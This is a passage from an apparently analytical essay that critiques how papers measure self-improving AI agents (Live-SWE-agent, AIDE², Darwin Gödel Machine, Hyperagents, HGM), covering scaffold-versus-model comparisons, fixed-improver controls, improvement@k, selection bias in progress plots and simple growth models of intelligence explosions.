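With GPT-5, Live-SWE-agent is a better scaffold than mini-SWE-agent, but the combination scores 5.8 points lower than mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro. Of these eight systems, Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro is the best overall, but Live-SWE-agent with GPT-5 mini is the best when the cost limit is 10 cents per task.

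When two systems differ in both scaffold and model, part of the gap may come from each. Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro leads mini-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet by 6.8 points, which splits into

6.8 = (77.4 − 74.2) + (74.2 − 70.6) = 3.2 + 3.6

The first part comes from changing the scaffold with Gemini 3 Pro, and the second from changing the model in mini-SWE-agent. Changing the scaffold first, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, gives 4.8 + 2.0 instead. So the scaffold's share is 3.2 or 4.8 points, depending on the model used to measure it. If a paper reports only the starting and final systems, readers can't calculate either split.

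Srikanth and colleagues ran the seed and final agents of AIDE² with several models, on a budget of $20 per run. On the programming contest problems of ALE-Bench, the final agent with Gemini 3 Flash reached a rating of 1858, while the seed agent with the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 reached 1796. A ranking of systems could therefore place the cheaper model first because it had the better scaffold. On the machine-learning competitions of MLE-Bench, Claude Fable 5 scored about the same with both scaffolds, within one standard error.

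### Live-SWE-agent's record scores

Xia and colleagues write in their abstract that Live-SWE-agent, at 77.4% on SWE-bench Verified, beats all existing software agents, including the best proprietary one. In the body of the paper, they narrow the claim to agents on the benchmark's leaderboard at the time of writing, in November 2025. Their comparison chart includes only agents that make a single attempt per task, so an agent that makes five attempts and submits the best one could score higher without appearing in it.

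This claim is about the best system, and the evidence about the scaffold is weaker. All four differences between Live-SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent favor Live-SWE-agent, which is some evidence for the scaffold, but each is less than two standard errors if the scores are treated as independent. Xia and colleagues also reused published scores for mini-SWE-agent instead of rerunning it. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists a score of 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro in another setup. Live-SWE-agent beats that score by six tasks out of 500, which could easily be due to chance.

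The second record is on SWE-Bench Pro, where both systems used Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8% of the 731 public tasks, and SWE-agent, a human-engineered scaffold of almost 7,000 lines, solved 43.6%. Xia and colleagues chose SWE-agent because it led the leaderboard, so this is the right kind of comparison for a claim about the best scaffold. But the difference is only 16 tasks, and its 95% interval runs from about −3 to +7 percentage points. Live-SWE-agent did about as well as a much larger scaffold, which is impressive, but the result doesn't establish that Live-SWE-agent is better.

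Any advantage also depends on the model. On a sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, making tools raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score from 62% to 76%, but GPT-5 nano's score fell from 44% to 14%. The smaller model often misunderstood the purpose of the tools and got stuck in a loop.

Live-SWE-agent discards its tools after each task, so it isn't self-improving under Ren and colleagues' definition, which requires lasting changes. People also wrote the prompt that distinguishes it from mini-SWE-agent. Even a clear record score would therefore show that letting a model write tools works well, but not whether a run that rewrites an agent can produce the best agent.

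The SWE-Bench Pro record no longer stands. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports 55.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, almost 10 points higher. Claude Opus 4.5 is a newer model, so the higher score doesn't show that Claude Code is the better scaffold. OpenAI found flawed tasks and memorised answers on SWE-bench Verified, so a record there now means less than it did in 2025.

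### The agent missing from AIDE²'s ranking

Srikanth and colleagues wanted to show that Weco's human-engineered research agent was a strong comparator for AIDE², so they ranked it on FML-Bench. Zou, Lam and colleagues (*FML-bench*, 2026) had already tested six research agents on the same 18 tasks, using GPT-5.4 and 100 steps per run. The score for a task is the improvement in its test result over the original code, divided by the range between the worst and best possible results. Weco's agent ranked above all six.

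The ranking leaves out a seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, which Zou and colleagues built themselves. This table adds it, along with AIDE²'s final agent:

| Agent | Mean improvement |
|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | 20.8% |
| AIDE²'s final agent | 19.9% |
| Weco's human-engineered agent | 19.6% |
| AI Scientist v2 | 19.3% |
| Autoresearch | 19.2% |
| AIDE | 17.8% |
| OpenEvolve | 15.1% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 13.2% |
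| AIRA | 13.2% |

Srikanth and colleagues say they left out AdaptiveSearch because they wanted to compare their agent with others whose developers had worked independently of the benchmark. This is reasonable for that purpose, since Zou and colleagues designed AdaptiveSearch after studying how the other agents had done on these 18 tasks. They had noticed that always building on the best solution works well when many small changes help, but gets stuck when few do. AdaptiveSearch therefore starts by building on the best solution and explores several branches once progress stalls. Its score on these tasks may overestimate how well it would do on new ones.

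But the reason for omitting AdaptiveSearch doesn't justify leaving it out of a claim about the best available agent. When it is included, neither of Weco's agents has the highest score.

The ranking of the top agents is very uncertain. Srikanth and colleagues themselves call the margins between the leading agents small relative to the noise. The standard errors of Weco's two agents are about 1 point. If five equally good agents all had a standard error of 1 point, chance alone would put the highest and lowest scores 2.3 points apart on average, and the top five agents in the table are only 1.6 points apart.

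Another limitation is that the top-ranked agent in this set has beaten modified versions of its rivals. Zou and colleagues replaced each agent's own code editor with a shared one to compare search strategies alone, and they point out that the agents might do better in their original form.

The ranking is good evidence that Weco's agent is in the leading group on FML-Bench, which makes it a suitable comparator for testing parity. AIDE²'s final agent scored about the same, so it is probably in that group too. These results don't show that either agent is the best available.

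### Starting from the best agent

Researchers can simplify the comparison by using the best available agent as the seed. Then S = B, so any true gain over the seed is also a gain over the best agent. If the seed was the best scaffold for the model used in the run, the result also supports the claim about scaffolds. The equality holds only for the set and date for which the seed was the best. If someone releases a better agent during the run, the result is a gain over the previous best agent.

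*Meta-Harness* (2026) comes close to this design. It starts from two strong open-source scaffolds, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA, and rewrites them for TerminalBench-2, a test of command-line work. With Claude Opus 4.6, the new scaffold scored 76.4%, versus 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA and 62.9% for Terminus 2, and ranked second among the leaderboard's Opus 4.6 agents. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 37.6% and ranked first, ahead of Goose at 35.5% and Terminus-KIRA at 33.7%.

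Neither seed was the best available agent with either model. With Opus, at least one agent on the leaderboard was better than even the new scaffold. With Haiku, Goose was better than both seeds, so an agent that scored 35% would have beaten its seeds without beating the best agent. The paper avoids this problem by stating the new scaffold's rank among agents with the same model.

A seed can be a well-known public scaffold and still be far from the best. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses Terminus 2 as one of its two coding seeds. With Claude Opus 4.6, Terminus 2 scored almost 12 points less than Terminus-KIRA on TerminalBench-2, so a run that started from Terminus 2 could gain 10 points and still produce a worse agent than one people had already built.

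The experiments on strategy and simulation games described earlier also come close to showing gains over the best available agent. They started from Claude Code and Codex, and their gains would qualify if no other scaffold did better than these two on those games with the same models.

The usual objection to a strong seed agent is that it leaves little room for a detectable gain. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 74.7% to 76.4% requires about 10,000 tasks per agent if the two agents attempt separate tasks. If both attempt the same tasks, and exactly one of them succeeds on 10% of those, it requires about 2,700, still far more than the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.1.

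Selection bias is also a bigger problem when the true gain is small. Suppose a run produces ten versions of an agent, all with a true success rate of 75%, and tests each on 89 tasks. If the scores are independent, the best version will appear to have gained about 7 points, four times the gain that *Meta-Harness* reports with Opus.

Tasks on which even the best agent often fails leave more room for a gain, but only if a better scaffold could prevent some of the failures. If the model's limits cause most of them, as Wang and colleagues suspect for Terminal-Bench, even an excellent method will produce little improvement.

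If a method fails to improve the best agent, the method may be weak, or there may be no much better scaffold to find. Running it from a weak seed as well would help distinguish these explanations. If it brings the weak seed up to the best agent's level but can't improve the best agent, it can probably reproduce what people have achieved, but there is no sign that it can go further. If it fails from both seeds, the method is probably at fault.

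When scores are close to their ceiling, agents can also improve by costing less. Suppose the best available agent solves 95% of tasks at $2 per task, and a run turns it into an agent that solves 95% at 50 cents per task. Without a cost limit, the new agent isn't superior. A limit of $1 per task excludes the old agent from the comparison, and the new one is then superior if no other agent within that limit solves as many tasks.

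## Whether an improved agent is better at making improvements

Improvement compounds only if earlier improvements help the agent find later ones, and a rising task score is poor evidence that they do. An improver that never changes can keep raising an agent's score because each edit builds on earlier ones, just as an engineer can make a program better every day without becoming a better engineer.

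Shrinking gains are also hard to interpret. Suppose an improver raises an agent's score from 20% to 35% in ten rounds, and an updated improver then raises it from 35% to 45% in another ten. The gain has fallen from 15 points to 10, but the easy fixes were already gone. If the original improver would have added only 3 points in the second ten rounds, the updated improver is far better despite its smaller gain.

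Researchers can separate these explanations by giving both improvers the same starting agent, tasks and budget. Let G(I, A) be the average gain that improver I produces from starting agent A. The updated improver I₁ is better than the original I₀, at least from A, if

G(I₁, A) > G(I₀, A)

In the example, A is the agent at 35%, and the two gains are 10 and 3 points. An ordinary self-improvement run doesn't measure the 3-point gain, because it never applies the original improver at the new starting point.

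### The assumption that better coders are better improvers

DGM never directly tests how well a parent improves agents. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at rewriting itself.

An agent that gets better at fixing bugs plausibly gets better at some of the work of improving itself. A tool that reliably replaces text helps an agent both fix a bug in Django and edit its own code. But rewriting an agent also requires judging what to change. A bug report describes the fault, and tests can show whether the fix works, whereas someone who changes an agent's prompt has to guess how the change will affect a model's behaviour on hundreds of tasks. In DGM, OpenAI's o1 does most of that guessing and stays the same throughout the run, so the parent agent mainly has to carry out o1's written request.

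*Hyperagents* (Zhang et al.) accepts the assumption that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself, but rejects the same assumption for other domains. An agent that gets better at writing poetry, for example, need not get better at modifying its own code.

In their experiments outside coding, the unmodified DGM failed at least partly because its prompt didn't fit the tasks. Its median score was 0.0 on both paper review and robot control after 100 rounds, which seems to support the objection. But DGM had prompted o1 to diagnose how to improve the agent's coding ability, and it did far better once the researchers rewrote the prompt for these tasks. We therefore can't infer from the original failure how much coding skill helps an improver.

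### DGM's fixed-improver control

A fixed-improver control is a run identical to the main one except that the improver stays the same. In a normal DGM run, the chosen parent rewrites its own code to produce a child, whereas in the control the seed agent rewrites the parent's code. The child still inherits the parent's earlier edits and the archive still grows, so improvements can accumulate, but they never change the improver.

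| Benchmark | Seed | Final agent, fixed improver | Final agent, updated improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 39.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (50 tasks) | 14.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% |

If C is the score of the control's final agent, the gain over the seed splits into

F − S = (C − S) + (F − C)

On SWE-bench, the control, which kept the seed agent as the improver, gained 19 points, and the full system, which updated the improver, gained 30, a difference of 11. On Polyglot, the gains were 14 and 24, a difference of 10. The seed was therefore a good enough improver to produce more than half of each gain. Zhang and colleagues conclude that updating the improver is essential for sustained progress, partly because the control's gains tapered off quickly.

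On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code in the normal run, compared with 32.5% in the control (about 41 and 26 agents out of 80). Producing a working agent doesn't require much skill, but the share that work is a more direct measure of the improver's skill than a benchmark score.

Updating the improver does not guarantee progress. In another run, Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so the newest working version always rewrote itself. Only 32.5% of the new agents in this run could edit code, and its final score was 23.0%, compared with 39.0% for the run with a fixed improver. Updating seems to help only if the search can return to earlier versions after a bad rewrite.

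Part of the 11-point advantage may also come from the seed's crude editing tool, which the control had to use for every rewrite, while improvers in the normal run acquired a better one. The better tool made them better improvers, but it was a one-time gain that engineers could have supplied before the run began. A control with a human-engineered agent such as OpenHands as the fixed improver would show whether DGM's updated improvers were better than one that people had already built.

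The Polyglot result is harder to explain. In that run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the agents and o3-mini solved the benchmark tasks. When both agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the final agent scored only 1.3 points higher on Polyglot than the seed. Yet the run that updated the improver finished 10 points ahead of the run that didn't, when updating should have made little difference if skill at Polyglot determined skill at rewriting. Either rewriting an agent requires skills that Polyglot hardly tests, such as editing long files, or much of the 10-point difference is due to chance.

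### Why researchers have to repeat whole runs

The control's 39.0% is 78 of 200 tasks. If both final agents attempted 200 tasks, the 11-point difference is about 2.2 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that one agent is better than the other. But the conclusion about updating is about two methods, each of which was run only once on SWE-bench.

Two runs of the same method can end with quite different scores, because DGM chooses parents at random and the models' output is also random. A lucky edit early in a run can benefit dozens of descendants. In the SWE-bench run, one agent in the archive led to a burst of later improvements. If the control had happened to find an equally productive agent, it might have finished with a much higher score.

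Testing the two final agents on more tasks would not solve this problem. If σ is the standard deviation of the final agents' true scores across repeated runs, the standard error of the difference between two single runs is about

√(2 × (σ² + p(1 − p)/n))

More tasks reduce only the second term. If σ were 5 points, the standard error would be about 8.6 points with 200 tasks per agent and about 7.1 with an unlimited number, so an 11-point difference would be unremarkable. If σ were 1 point, the same difference would be about twice the standard error with 200 tasks. The published SWE-bench results don't show which value of σ is closer to the truth.

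Polyglot provides slightly more evidence. The three normal runs averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and the only control run scored 28.0%. If control runs varied as much as normal runs, a t-test would give p ≈ 0.04. That assumption is uncertain, and three runs give a very imprecise estimate of the variation, but the result favours updating.

The normal run also cost more than the control on SWE-bench, about $22,000 compared with about $10,000, although both had 80 rounds. This is probably partly because more agents in the normal run worked well enough to qualify for longer tests. The control gained 1.9 points per $1,000 and the normal run gained 1.4, but this doesn't show that the control is the more efficient method, because early gains are usually cheaper than later ones.

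A fairer comparison would use the best score DGM had reached when it had spent $10,000, or give the control another $12,000. Zhang and colleagues reply that a method that keeps improving is worth more than a cheaper one that stagnates. This is reasonable if the control had stagnated, but the evidence for that is a single run in which its progress tapered off.

### Later fixed-improver controls

Zhang and colleagues ran the hyperagents and their fixed-improver control five times each. In robot control, the median final score was 0.372 for the hyperagents and 0.213 for the control, and the 95% intervals did not overlap (0.355 to 0.436 and 0.180 to 0.348). This is better evidence than DGM's because it includes the variation between runs.

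In paper review, the median score was 0.710 when the improver was updated and 0.0 in the control, where it wasn't. The control usually failed because it never learned to give its answer in the required format. Its improver had a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase. An improver that fails to detect that the grader is rejecting every answer is easy to improve on, so this result is weak evidence of how much updating would help a competent one.

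*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) used much newer models to test updating the agent that does the rewriting. The agent rewrites itself using records of earlier rewriting sessions, including the tools it used and the errors it met, and sees no benchmark tasks or scores during the search. Each search follows two lines of descent for ten generations. In the control, the initial agent does all the rewriting but can still read the records.

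| Models | Initial agent | Fixed improver | Updated improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 75.0% | 74.6% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 81.7% | 83.8% | 86.7% |

The scores are averages of the two final agents on 120 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Over 240 attempts, the updated improver's agents solved four more tasks than the control's with GPT-5.6 and seven more with DeepSeek V4. Both differences are less than one standard error, and each condition had only one search. The differences are in the same direction as DGM's but much smaller, even though the initial agent was adapted from DGM's seed and had the same crude editing tool.

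With GPT-5.6, agents in both lines of descent built a program for reading the records of earlier rewriting sessions. They used it to study and copy each other's improvements, but not on any of 269 benchmark tasks. A benchmark score would not reflect the benefit of such a tool, even if it made the agent much better at making improvements.

Yang and colleagues call for independent repeat searches. With DeepSeek V4, the search cost $4.03, and testing both final agents on the 120 tasks cost about $4 more. At similar prices, 20 runs with updating and 20 without would cost about $330 in total, far less than a single DGM run.

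### Improvement@k and the transfer experiment

A fixed-improver control compares two whole runs, but it doesn't measure the skill of any particular improver. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues introduce a measure for this called improvement@k. It takes an improver M, a starting agent A, a task and a limit of k new agents. M generates the new agents from A and its descendants and does not change during the process. The researchers choose the best new agent by its score on validation tasks, then calculate

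improvement@k = (test score of the chosen agent) − (test score of A)

Using separate tasks for validation and testing keeps lucky selection from inflating the result. The measure still depends on the number of attempts, k, and the starting agent, A. One improver might be better over 5 attempts and another over 50, and an improver that is good at repairing a broken agent may be little help with a good one.

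Zhang and colleagues used this measure to test whether an improver that had developed on some tasks would also be better at making improvements on a new one. They took one hyperagent from each of five runs on paper review and robot control. In each run, they chose the hyperagent whose descendants had gained the most, giving less weight to gains many generations later. The new task was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and each improver could generate 50 new agents.

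A hyperagent contains both an improver and a task agent, so either could be responsible for a good result. The researchers therefore transferred the two parts separately as well as together. The table gives the median improvement@50, with 95% intervals:

| | Initial task agent | Transferred task agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Initial improver** | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) | 0.100 (0.0 to 0.560) |
| **Transferred improver** | 0.620 (0.550 to 0.660) | 0.630 (0.540 to 0.630) |

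The transferred improver produced nearly all of the benefit. Only the improver differs within the left column, which therefore directly compares G(I₁, A) with G(I₀, A). Starting from A, the improvers that developed in the earlier runs were clearly better than the original. Agents from the version of DGM with customised prompts showed no such benefit, with a median improvement@50 of 0.0.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to general features that the hyperagents had added to themselves. One kept a history of scores and calculated whether they were rising. Another stored notes on what had or hadn't worked, such as a warning that the latest change had made a paper reviewer accept almost everything. Both features would plausibly help on a new task.

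The size of the benefit is less impressive, because the starting agent scored 0.0 only because its answers were in the wrong format. The grader accepts four grades, so an agent that guessed at random in the right format would score about 0.25 if all four were equally common. The improvers had already met this formatting problem in paper review. They may have learned a general method for improving agents, or may mainly have learned to check the output format first.

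A longer experiment is consistent with the second explanation. Zhang and colleagues ran hyperagents on mathematics grading for 200 rounds and let the improver keep changing. Runs that started from a transferred hyperagent reached a median of 0.640, and runs that started from the initial one reached 0.610, but the difference was not significant. The transferred hyperagents seem to have had an early advantage that mostly disappeared with time.

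Starting from an agent that already works would be a harder test of an improver. In one run, a transferred improver started from the hand-built ProofAutoGrader and improved on it by 0.030. Zhang and colleagues report no run in which the initial improver started from the same grader, so their results don't show how much the transferred improver's earlier development contributed to the gain.

### AIDE²'s ignition test

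Srikanth and colleagues argue that a self-improved agent should take over the job of rewriting agents only if it does that job better than the agent that discovered it. They compared the two in what they call an ignition test. Weco's human-engineered research agent had done the rewriting in the main run, so it was the natural baseline.

The challenger was the best agent from the first half of the main run, produced at step 47. Both improvers started by rewriting this agent's code. Each did three independent runs of 50 steps, and the researchers graded the results on the tasks from the main run. The self-improved agent's runs ended at a mean grade of 0.780 and the human-engineered agent's at 0.782. The self-improved agent's average got close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-engineered agent.

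Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive on both final grades and speed. They say only that the self-improved agent was not obviously worse at making improvements. The design is sound, because the starting agent was the same and only the improver differed, but three runs per improver are too few. Even if all three runs of one improver had beaten all three runs of the other, a standard rank test would have given p = 0.10. The near-tie doesn't show that the improvers are equally good either, because results varied between runs and the researchers had not set a margin within which they would count the two as equal.

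More runs would take a long time, or a great deal of computing at once. Suppose the final grade varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.01 between two improvers, the researchers would need about 17 runs of each. The 100-step main run took eight days, so 34 runs of 50 steps would take about 136 days if done one after another.

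Even a clear result from the ignition test would not have shown whether the agents became better improvers over the run, because the test only compares a self-improved agent with a human-engineered one. Researchers would also have to test the seed in the same role. If the seed had also reached 0.780, the first 47 steps would have added nothing measurable to the agent's skill as an improver. If it had reached only 0.760, those steps might have added a lot, even though the self-improved agent tied with the human-engineered one.

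The main run doesn't test this either, because the human-engineered agent, which ran on a stronger model than the agents it rewrote, was the improver throughout. None of the seven accepted rewrites changed that agent, so none of the rise from 0.703 to 0.778 came from updating the improver.

Whether this counts as self-improvement depends on what the self is. The improver and the agents it rewrote share a basic design, so one can reasonably describe the whole system as an AI research agent improving AI research agents. But the agent whose score rose did not produce its own improvements, and the system that did had a better model and two years of human engineering. The ignition test came closer to self-improvement because the self-improved agent began by rewriting a copy of itself, but this improver also stayed fixed for all 50 steps.

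### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang and colleagues, who developed the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), call an agent and all its descendants a clade. They would like to know the expected score of the best agent in the clade at the end of the search. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, knowing this expected score exactly would be enough to make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

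No one can know it during a search, so HGM estimates it by pooling test results:

estimate = (tasks solved by the whole clade) / (tasks attempted by the whole clade)

Suppose one agent has solved 4 of 10 tasks, its child 12 of 20 and its grandchild 14 of 20. The estimate for the first agent pools their results, giving 30/50, or 60%, although its own score is 40%. Another agent has solved 11 of 20, but its two children have solved only 5 of 20 and 4 of 10, so its estimate is 20/50, or 40%. HGM would usually build on the first agent, even though the second has the higher score of its own, at 55%. The choice is partly random, and agents with few test results have a better chance of being chosen despite a low estimate.

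To check whether benchmark scores predict an agent's value to the search, Wang and colleagues examined the family trees from completed runs. For each agent, they found the highest score among its descendants and correlated it with the guide that each method uses. A correlation of 1 would be perfect prediction, and 0 would be none. These figures give more weight to agents with more test results:

| Guide | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
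|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score, as used by SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Agent's own score, as used by DGM | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| HGM's pooled estimate | 0.78 | 0.63 |

To keep the comparison fair, the pooled estimate leaves out the agent itself and the branch that contains its best descendant. An agent's own score accounts for only about 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score. This challenges DGM's assumption that better coding agents are also better at making improvements. *Hyperagents* criticizes that assumption in general but accepts it for coding.

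But the test probably understates how well scores predict an agent's skill as an improver. Many of the scores come from few tasks, which makes them noisy, and noise lowers any correlation. The measure also favours ancestors. A parent's descendants include all of its child's descendants, so the child can never have a higher value than the parent, even if it is a much better improver. Every other agent descends from the seed, so none can have a higher value than the seed, which typically has one of the lowest scores in the tree. This would weaken the correlation even if better coders were better improvers.

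The advantage of HGM's estimate also depends on how agents are weighted. When every agent counts equally, the correlations on SWE-bench are quite close, at 0.51 for HGM, 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for DGM. On Polyglot, HGM keeps a large lead, at 0.87 compared with 0.27 for SICA and 0.36 for DGM.

An agent's descendants can also do well for reasons other than its skill at rewriting. They inherit its code, so a good memory system or editing tool may help them whichever agent does the next rewrite. This doesn't matter when choosing which agent to build on, since the search benefits either way, but it is a serious problem when measuring an agent's skill as an improver. The *Hyperagents* experiment avoids this problem by transferring the improver without the task agent.

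### Random search with the same budget

A fixed-improver control still has the benefit of building on earlier edits. Random search would remove that too. The seed would write many independent rewrites of itself, the researchers would test them all, and the best would be the final agent. No rewrite would build on another. If R is the score of that agent, the gain over the seed splits into three parts:

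F − S = (R − S) + (C − R) + (F − C)

R − S is what the search gains from making many attempts, C − R is what it gains from building on earlier edits, and F − C is what it gains from updating the improver. In DGM's published results on SWE-bench, F − C is 11 points and the other two gains add up to 19. The results include no random search, so they don't show how the 19 points split between those two gains.

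Making many attempts could account for much of the gain. A single edit can make a large difference when an agent is still weak, as adding a tool for finding definitions did in SICA's run. The $22,000 that DGM's run cost would pay for testing about 60 independent rewrites on 60 tasks each, and a few of those rewrites would probably include a decent editing tool.

The budget has to include writing the agents as well as testing them. The final scores have to come from held-out tasks, because the best of 60 rewrites would have an inflated score on the tasks used to pick it.

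A milder version would keep the family tree but choose parents at random, ignoring their scores. This would test the ways of choosing parents that Wang and colleagues compared in SICA, DGM and HGM. They gave all three systems the same starting agent and a limit of 800 single-task tests, although errors stopped SICA's SWE-bench run early. All three improved on the starting agent's 40% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks. If a run with random parents did about as well, the systems' gains would owe little to how they choose which agent to improve.

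## Whether improvement continues and compounds

Papers describe self-improvement runs as sustained, cumulative, compounding or accelerating, but each word refers to a different property. In the definitions below, ability means how good an agent truly is, as opposed to its score on one test.

### Four properties of a run

| Property | Definition | Observation that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated gains | Ability rises at several separate points in the run | Versions from successive points do better and better on held-out tasks |
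| Gains that build on earlier ones | Later versions keep earlier gains and add to them | The final agent beats the best of equally many independent rewrites of the seed |
| Compounding | Earlier improvements make later ones larger, faster or cheaper to find | Starting from the same agent with the same budget, the updated improver gains more than the original one |
| Acceleration | Ability rises by more and more per unit of time or money | Equal slices of the budget produce growing gains in ability |

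Repeated gains don't have to build on each other. Suppose an improver produces 40 independent rewrites of the seed, and the tenth scores higher than the third, and the fortieth higher than the tenth. The best score has risen twice, but the fortieth rewrite uses nothing from the other two.

Performance can accelerate without compounding, in which earlier improvements make the improver better at finding later ones. Suppose an engineer finds one change every week that makes a program 10% faster. A program that handled 100 requests a second will handle 110 after one week, 121 after two and 133 after three. The weekly gains grow even though the engineer is getting no better at finding changes. Conversely, an engineer who learns from every change may still achieve less each week because the remaining problems are harder.

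### What a progress plot leaves open

Progress plots usually show the best score so far after each round. This curve can never fall, so failed rewrites don't appear in it, and a lucky score can raise it permanently.

Suppose a run produces 100 equally good agents and tests each one once. The expected best score is 1.5 standard errors above their true score after 10 agents and 2.5 after all 100. The plot would rise quickly and then flatten, like real progress with diminishing returns. It would also show several separate improvements. The chance that the kth agent has the highest score so far is 1/k, so the expected number of new records after the first agent is

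1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

Scoring every version again on held-out tasks removes this selection bias, but agents can still make real gains when the improver never changes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the score of the fixed-improver control rose from 20% to 39%.

The shape of the curve is misleading too, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. Suppose an agent with ability A solves a share A/(1 + A) of the tasks, and its ability grows exponentially:

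| Round | Ability | Score | Gain in ability | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% | | |
| 10 | 2.7 | 73% | 1.7 | 23 points |
| 20 | 7.4 | 88% | 4.7 | 15 points |
| 30 | 20.1 | 95% | 12.7 | 7 points |
| 40 | 54.6 | 98% | 34.5 | 3 points |

An agent's ability can keep accelerating while its benchmark score levels off. A benchmark can also make steady improvement look like acceleration. If most of the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, an agent that improves at a steady pace will score close to zero for a long time and then solve most of them within a few rounds.

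### A simple growth model

To separate these effects, it helps to model ability on a scale without an upper limit. A common model is

dA/dt = cA^b

The left side is the rate at which ability A rises, c sets the overall speed, and b determines how the rate depends on the ability already reached. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, analyses this equation as a model of AI systems that help to build better AI systems. If ability starts at 1 and c is 0.1 per round, three values of b give these results:

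| Round | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 7.39 | No value: infinite at round 10 |

With b = 0, every round adds the same amount. With b between 0 and 1, growth accelerates but is slower than exponential. For example, with b = 0.5, ability reaches 4 at round 20. With b = 1, growth is exponential. With b above 1, ability becomes infinite at a finite time, t* = A₀^(1 − b)/((b − 1)c), where A₀ is the starting ability. As Ord points out, researchers who use such models expect them to stop fitting before then.

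After two rounds the three curves are almost the same, so a short run can't distinguish steady progress from explosive growth unless the measurements are very precise.

Now suppose that improvements get harder to find. Let the improver's skill grow in proportion to A^p, and let the effort needed for one more unit of ability grow in proportion to A^h. The rate of improvement is then

dA/dt = cA^(p − h)

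so b = p − h. An improver that never changes has p = 0. With h = 1, so that doubling ability doubles the effort needed for the next unit, the gains are:

| Improver | p | b | Gain in rounds 1–10 | Gain in rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 0 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Improves slowly | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Improves in proportion to ability | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Improves with the square of ability | 2 | 1 | 1.72 | 4.67 |

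Improvement compounds in every row except the first, but it accelerates only in the last row. In this model, compounding requires p > 0, acceleration requires p > h, and growth faster than exponential requires p > h + 1.

Srikanth and colleagues, who built AIDE², suggest that diminishing returns will turn into accelerating ones only if the discovered agents are better improvers than the agent that discovered them. If improvements get harder to find, this condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the improver also has to get better faster than the difficulty grows.

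The difficulty exponent h can be negative. The engineer who finds a 10% speed-up every week has h = −1, because each change adds more speed when the program is already fast. Economic models of research include this effect. In the version Ord describes, AI systems do all the research and b = 1 + λ − β. The 1 is there because ideas multiply each other's effects, λ measures how much more progress comes from more research labour, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

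The result can depend heavily on λ. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its model with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, taken from an earlier study of AI research. With these values, b is 1.39, and ability becomes infinite after about 17 months at the assumed starting speed. But in Ord's version λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With the same β, b is then at most 0.99, so growth is slower than exponential. Li and colleagues say their dates are not forecasts, and neither value of b is an estimate for agents that rewrite their scaffolds.

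*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines a "software intelligence explosion" more strictly than acceleration. The percentage growth rate itself must keep rising, so a temporary speed-up or a return to constant growth does not qualify. In the simple model, this requires b > 1.

### Limits on a run with a fixed model

A constant b is a doubtful assumption for scaffold rewriting, since an unchanged model limits what even the best scaffold can achieve. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, 2026) argues that an agent revising its own work meets diminishing returns unless it enlarges the set of changes it can make. The paper proposes an experiment to test this but doesn't run it. It also examines 401 real software development sessions, in which the amount of code changed falls from one saved version to the next. Programmers showed the same pattern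 before AI tools existed, so it doesn't explain why current agents level off.

A limit can remain invisible for a long time. Suppose growth starts out exponential but ability cannot exceed K = 5:

dA/dt = 0.1 × A × (1 − A/5)

Ability starts at 1 and reaches 2.0 after 10 rounds, 3.2 after 20, 4.2 after 30 and 4.7 after 40. Someone who stopped at round 20 would see improvement accelerating, because the second ten rounds added more than the first. If they continued to round 40, they would see the run approaching a plateau.

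The time each round of improvement takes also limits growth. Ord shows that ability can't become infinite in finite time unless the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, shrinks rapidly towards zero. Li and colleagues reach a similar result for models with a fixed delay before each improvement takes effect. AIDE²'s main run took eight days for 99 rewrites, or about two hours per rewrite, and most of the cost was testing. A better improver might need fewer rewrites, but each one would still have to be tested. Improvement could still be faster than exponential under these conditions, but it could follow the b = 2 curve all the way up only if testing also got faster.

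### How to estimate b

In the simple model, the logarithm of the rate of improvement is a straight-line function of the logarithm of ability, with slope b. Two points along a run are enough for a rough estimate:

b = log(rate₂/rate₁) / log(A₂/A₁)

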